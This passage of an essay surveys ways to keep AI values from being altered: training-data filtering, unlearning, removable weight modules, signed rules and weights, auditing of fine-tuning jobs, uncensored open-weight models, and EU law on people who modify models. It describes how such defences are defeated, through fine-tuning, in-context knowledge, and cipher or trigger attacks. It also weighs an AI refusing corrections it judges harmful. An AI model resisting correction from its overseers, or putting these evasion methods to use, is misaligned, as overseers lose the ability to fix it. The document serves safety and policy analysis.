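The principle seems sensible for a powerful machine with a narrow job, which it can do almost as well without a ranking of terrible outcomes. It is much harder to apply to a machine whose job is to look after people.

### Filtering dangerous subjects out of training data

No one has built an AGI with V inside it, so the case for Yudkowsky's principle rests on argument. But researchers can test what happens when a language model never learns a dangerous technical subject. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon.

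They first had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 scientific papers on such biology. Software then flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, roughly 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version had a second, smaller model review the flagged documents in the last stage of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

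O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. In the original question set, the longest answer was correct 46% of the time, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, where the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities such as common sense and general knowledge.

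The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words and word fragments) of the missing biology, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breakers, a defence added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not very many. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and an attacker could train for longer. The researchers think good training material might be harder to get than computing power, since the set of papers and test questions they used had cost its makers over $200,000. An attacker would need to find text that was actually dangerous and know enough to recognise it.

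An easier way round the filter is to include the missing information with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a particular paper. Filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and the summaries. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could simply read it. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may need the model's explanation more than the paper.

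### How much filtering achieves elsewhere

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported a more modest result. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data lowered a model's score on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. That cut its margin over guessing by about a third, without significant loss on other tasks. Stricter filtering began to weaken its performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. The team did not test whether further training would restore the removed knowledge.

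Filtering is difficult partly because dangerous sentences appear in harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It also lost a little knowledge of biology, but not of other sciences.

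A model that has never learned a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. They think it only had to detect unfamiliar words. The filtered model was worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach it to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

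Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine, and strengthened filtering with what amounts to a deliberate sign error. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the medical documents that had been filtered out, with the sign reversed, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model does. The table gives the results for models with about a billion weights.

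| Method | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents, with reversed steps during training | 2.09 million tokens |

With the reversed steps, the attack was about 20 times as long as with document filtering alone. On medical questions, though, the advantage over token filtering was gone by the end of the longest attack.

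The first row is more worrying, because 0.10 million tokens is about the length of a novel, while O'Brien and colleagues' filter withstood 300 million. But the tests were very different. An attacker can probably improve a model's predictions of medical articles partly by teaching it their style, without teaching it many facts. The unfiltered model was also small and had less medical knowledge for the filtered model to match. Still, developers should be wary of quoting the larger number as if it applied to every filtered model.

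Filtering may also suit specialised scientific models, which developers usually release with open weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made models worse at tasks involving these proteins but not at others, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

Outsiders rarely know how heavily a commercial model's training data was filtered. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

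### Removing knowledge afterwards, or keeping it in one place

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers would rather remove knowledge from a finished model. Unlearning methods try to do this, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes from earlier tests that they mostly seem to hide the knowledge instead. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% after an attacker retrained leading unlearned models.

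Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but confines the knowledge to a part that developers can remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia with a small share of its weights reserved for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. Text labelled as safe trained the rest of the model with the reserved weights switched off, and text with no clear label could change any of the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

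Unlike filtering, this method does not need perfect labels. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, presumably because those weights already predicted it best. In the Wikipedia experiment, an attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the model's knowledge of biology, the same as with strict filtering, compared with 13 million for an unlearning method. However, learning everything else took about 6% more computing power.

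In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. A developer can switch on only the modules a user needs, so one training run replaces five. Models with up to 5 billion weights performed much like models trained on filtered data. The tests used an attack with only about half a million tokens, which the researchers describe as a limited adversary. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models made of many smaller "expert" networks, moving hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can delete.

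A removable module protects people only if the developer removes it before releasing the weights. Someone who stole the complete model would find the virology knowledge intact and in one place, like a robot's value module.

### Knowledge that a considerate machine needs

Filtering has been much less successful against bad behaviour than against technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that removed toxic and other harmful text from training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or obedience to harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford add that a model trained without insults has still seen most of the words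 in them, used in other ways.

Developers might instead be able to confine unintended behaviour to a set of weights they can remove. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes training with rewards in which detected examples of the behaviour change only those weights. The method depends on detecting the behaviour, and it doesn't remove the knowledge of how to hurt someone.

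Leaving out technical knowledge can therefore limit harm that requires rare expertise, such as making a biological weapon, whether an attacker has removed the model's refusals or made the model malicious. This works as long as nobody supplies the missing knowledge. It does little to prevent lies, manipulation or cruelty, because any model trained on ordinary text knows enough to attempt them. Yudkowsky's proposal would limit how terrible a reversed AGI's goal could be, but it would not stop that AGI from killing people. It also would not help against someone who removes a chatbot's refusals.

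The care assistant would work just as well without any knowledge of virology. But if its developers removed everything it knew about food allergies, it might serve the peanut noodles out of ignorance, without being inverted. It could also do harm unknowingly if it lacked much of what a carer knows about pain, fear and loneliness.

The nursing home could still restrict what the assistant learns about each resident. If the kitchen took every dish containing peanuts off the resident's menu before sending it, the assistant could choose her lunch without knowing about her allergy. An inverted assistant would then bring her the pasta, which she likes least but can safely eat. The disadvantage is that an assistant working as intended could not warn her if a visitor offered her peanut cake.

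## Can restricted access and law protect values that design cannot?

The makers of a care assistant can try to protect the people it feeds by controlling who is able to change it. Withholding information from the assistant isn't enough, because it needs some information about those people. In 2018, Winfield considered several ways to control who can change a robot, as he worried that an unscrupulous manufacturer, a badly chosen setting or a hacker might corrupt its ethics.

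### Locks for a robot's ethics

Winfield had no technical remedy for unscrupulous manufacturers, because they would be the ones installing it. Writing in Robohub, he relied instead on companies' fear of exposure and on standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. Such a guide can help an honest company notice hazards it had overlooked, but a dishonest company can ignore it. In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield noted that none of the proposed principles for robotics was yet legally binding.

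His remedy for adjustable settings is to hard-code the ethics, which would stop a technician from choosing a harmful setting by mistake. But a mistake made at the factory would then stay in every robot until the manufacturer sent out a new version.

Winfield suggested encryption and authentication to protect against hackers. Encryption scrambles the rules, so an intruder without the key can't read them or edit them meaningfully. But the robot has to unscramble the rules to follow them, so a readable copy must exist somewhere in the machine while it runs.

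Authentication, commonly done with a digital signature, checks that the rules are the ones the manufacturer approved. The manufacturer computes a hash of the rules and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but making a new one takes the secret key. If a hacker adds a minus sign to the rules, the hash changes and the check fails. To get around this, the hacker would have to steal the secret key or disable the robot's signature check. But a valid signature shows only who approved the rules, so the robot would still accept a mistake that the manufacturer had signed.

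The robot also needs a way to respond when the check fails. Besides the responses from 2016 and 2018, it could restore its last approved rules if it keeps a signed copy of them.

| Response to a failed check | If someone has inverted the rules | If someone has only blocked the connection to the server |
|---|---|---|
| Stop working (2016) | The resident gets no lunch from the robot | The same |
| Carry on without explicit ethics (2018) | The robot brings whatever anyone orders | The same |
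| Return to the last approved rules | The robot serves her as before | The same, but it misses any recent correction |

Carrying on without ethics is less careless than it looks, because it turns an attempted inversion into a removal, which leaves the hacker with an obedient robot instead of a malicious one. Returning to the last approved rules seems best for the care assistant, although an attacker could use this to keep the robot on an old version with a known fault.

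### Private weights and signed weights

Keeping a language model's weights private protects it better than trained defences, which an attacker can usually remove with enough fine-tuning. But it doesn't stop insiders, such as whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025, and the protection ends once someone steals the weights.

Developers can sign a model's weights in the same way they can sign a robot's rules. A hospital that downloaded the model could then confirm that nobody had altered it on the way. The signature would also have to cover the system prompt, because an edit like the one to Grok leaves the weights unchanged.

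Such a check protects people who want the original model, but anyone who wants an altered one will skip it unless the hardware blocks unsigned weights. Nearly every capable chip would have to block them, including chips that people already own, and somebody would have to sign every harmless fine-tuned model. Regulators are far from achieving this. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they still lack an independent technical way to confirm how much computing power a developer used in training, or whether someone has evaded a legal threshold by fine-tuning.

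### Screening customers' fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a closed model for its customers can inspect both the training data and the resulting model before anyone uses it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested how well such an inspection could work.

Researchers collected eight attacks from earlier studies, including the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, number sequences from a misaligned model, and data that teaches a model to discuss harmful subjects in cipher. All eight got past the existing defences of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Ordinary content filters missed them because each training example looked harmless on its own. Several of the fine-tuned models looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful requests and misbehaved only when a tester used the right cipher or trigger.

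The auditor was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4. It could read the training data, query the model from before and after fine-tuning, and run tests tailored to the suspected attack. It then scored the job's risk from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of each attack and 20 of each of five harmless jobs. With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless jobs. At the same false alarm rate, it caught 23.1% when it could only read the data and 1.4% when it could only query the models.

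This is a large improvement on filters that missed every attack, but the headline detection rate depends heavily on allowing a false-alarm rate of 1%, or one of the 100 audits of harmless jobs. When no false alarms were allowed, detection with the same tools fell to 6.2%, while a smaller set of tools caught 45.3% of attacks. Some of the false alarms may have been justified, since harmless data can weaken a model's safety and the auditor sometimes noticed this.

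Most real customers are presumably honest, which makes screening harder. If 10 out of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the auditor would flag about 6 of them at the reported rates, along with 100 harmless ones. A large company could afford to have people review the flagged jobs, but about 4 attackers would get through, and those it caught could try again under other names.

### Altered copies of open models

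Nobody can screen what people do with published weights. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models with deliberately removed safeguards that people uploaded to the largest public model-sharing site between January 2024 and March 2026. Others then made 8,164 compressed copies, many of which can run on an ordinary computer. Deleting an original achieves little because copies remain in other accounts and on other sites.

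Until November 2025, making one of these models required a working knowledge of how language models work internally. Then a tool appeared that automated the job, and production rose from about 89 new models a month to about 338. By the end of the survey, at least 1,055 accounts had produced at least one, although 61% of them published only one.

Distribution is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so a hosting site could start with those accounts if it wanted to slow the spread. Ease of installation seems to matter more than the number of models. New applications built on altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began before the new tool existed, and 10a Labs links it to a service that made the models easier to install. The think tank CERRE (2025) similarly describes platforms that host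 large numbers of models as influential intermediaries.

10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or malware. It classified the rest as ambiguous, including general chatbots and document-processing software. These are counts of software projects, so they don't measure how many people use the applications or how much harm the applications do.

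Download figures can mislead too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found an average of 15,461 downloads per "uncensored" model. But its list includes ordinary base models, which never had safeguards to remove. The most downloaded entry, at about 20 million, is one of these.

### The case for open weights

Much of what researchers know about refusal directions, emergent misalignment and the failure of trained defences comes from models they could inspect and alter. The EU's AI Act gives further reasons to favour open release, including innovation, economic growth and transparency. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company.

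Open weights even offer some protection against Winfield's unscrupulous manufacturer. The maker of a closed model can change it overnight, and customers may not notice that it has started to serve someone else's interests. A nursing home with its own copy of an open model can keep the version it tested, compare it with the next one and decide whether to switch.

Careful owners get these benefits, but altered copies can harm people who never chose to use them. How serious the harm is depends on what the model can do. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% of the altered models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. A model that size is usually less help to a criminal than a leading one. Publication is easiest to defend when the worst likely misuse is tolerable, or when the model never learned the most dangerous subjects. It gets harder as models become more capable, because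 nobody can recall the copies.

### What EU law asks of people who alter models

The AI Act is the most developed law on altered general-purpose models. It puts most duties on a model's provider, whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Providers must document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

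These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its capacity is limited. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

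The Act does not specify when someone who changes a model becomes its provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the change took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, someone would therefore have to fine-tune it on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. The 6,000 insecure coding tasks that misaligned GPT-4o would total 3 million tokens if they averaged 500 each, so an attacker would have to train on them more than 1.6 million times to reach it. Erasing a refusal direction costs less than $5 in computing, so it would also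 fall far below the threshold.

The European Commission calls the threshold only an "indicative criterion", so stripping the refusals from a very capable model could still count as a significant change in systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower, saying that people who alter a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they pass the one-third mark. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission wants to spare the many businesses that make harmless adjustments, and it accepts that few alterations currently reach the threshold.

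Compliance specialists warned within months that this approach might miss changes that take little computing power. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) add in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that a business may be unable to estimate how much computing power went into somebody else's model. The Commission provides fixed fallback thresholds for this case, but they are also far above the computing power needed to remove refusals.

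Below the threshold, it is unclear who is responsible. The law firm Orrick says in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that responsibility seems to stay with the original provider, even for changes somebody else made. This could work between companies with a contract, because the provider can demand reports and audits, but it makes little sense when an anonymous stranger has downloaded the weights. Responsibility is also unclear when a company fine-tunes a model to a customer's order. The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor in deciding who made a change, so the company doing the fine-tuning might itself be responsible for the result.

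Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If the organisation does not count as a provider, nobody has to assess the altered model. Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured search for serious new risks. Someone who changed a model's weights to disable its refusals would then normally become a provider, however little computing power it took. Someone who used a system prompt to instruct the model to produce hate speech or deceive people could also become one.

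This fits the evidence on fine-tuning much better than a threshold alone. But a scan finds only the risks someone thinks to look for, and emergent misalignment surprised even specialists. A small business that unknowingly trained a model on flawed code might test the model's coding but never ask it what it would do as ruler of the world.

Becoming a provider might not change much anyway. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold for the most advanced models. If someone releases an altered model of that size under an open-source licence, the main duties left are the copyright policy and the summary of training data, neither of which has to mention that the refusals have been removed.

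### Other laws that cover altered systems

The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Anyone who substantially modifies one becomes its provider, regardless of how much computing power the modification uses. But lawmakers have postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which could include care robots.

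Some rules depend on what a system produces, so they apply however easy or hard it was to alter the system. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes an EU ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

Liability law may matter more to the person harmed. EU countries have until December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive that explicitly covers software. As Hacker and Holweg explain, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. If a supplier sold an inverted care assistant that injured the resident, she could claim compensation from the supplier. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, but not discrimination.

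The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but product liability law applies there too. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio case in which the court said that failing to design against foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. A future court might apply that reasoning to a developer whose safeguards are too easy to remove.

All these laws work best against identifiable companies with assets. They might deter a manufacturer from exploiting its customers, the risk Winfield had no technical answer to. They are much weaker against a hacker in another country or an anonymous uploader.

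### Telling correction from sabotage

Suppose a new test shows that the resident in the nursing home is no longer allergic to peanuts, and a nurse deletes the allergy from the resident's record. A poisoner would make the same edit. The care assistant can't distinguish the two edits by their content, so it has to consider who made the change and on what evidence.

Strong protection against change also preserves any bad values a system has when the protection is added. OpenAI's researchers mostly repaired a misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. A defence that blocked all fine-tuning would have prevented this repair.

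One option is to fix the values before release and let nobody change them, as Winfield proposed for adjustable settings. This may suit a simple machine with a few well-tested rules, but not a chatbot, because developers keep finding faults after release. For example, OpenAI could withdraw the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users only because the company still controlled the model.

Another position is that a system should accept any change its legitimate operators approve. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility lets people fix mistakes the system can't recognise, but it also lets a dishonest owner, or a thief with the access key, install whatever values they like.

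A system could instead refuse changes that it judged would make it do harm, even if its owner ordered them. This would protect the resident from a home that wanted to poison her. But an assistant that still treated her as allergic would predict that the nurse's edit would lead to peanut noodles, an outcome scored −10, and so would have a reason to block the edit. A malicious system could protect its values in the same way. Until people can reliably check a system's values, it seems safer to let them correct it than to rely on it to recognise a bad correction.

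Supporters of open weights would leave the decision to whoever owns each copy. EU law protects this freedom to some extent, because a licence counts as open-source under the Act only if it lets people modify the model freely, though the Commission allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Under this arrangement, no central authority can corrupt or correct every copy.

Regulators of medical devices have a more practical way to separate authorised changes from unauthorised ones. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan sets out how the manufacturer may retrain the system and which tests each new version must pass. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. Similarly, under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system does not count as a substantial modification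 if it was foreseen in the original assessment.

Advance approval works well for routine updates but is less useful for errors nobody foresaw, which may be the ones that most urgently need correcting. The tests also have to detect the damage, and the model trained on poisoned fish recipes could have passed a test that never mentioned fishing.

Requiring two people to approve changes would reduce the danger from any one person, as in Arkin's "two-key" design for his military governor. If a nurse and a doctor both had to approve changes to the allergy record, neither could poison the resident by editing it alone. But if the resident developed a new allergy on a night when no doctor was on duty, the nurse could not add it in time for breakfast.
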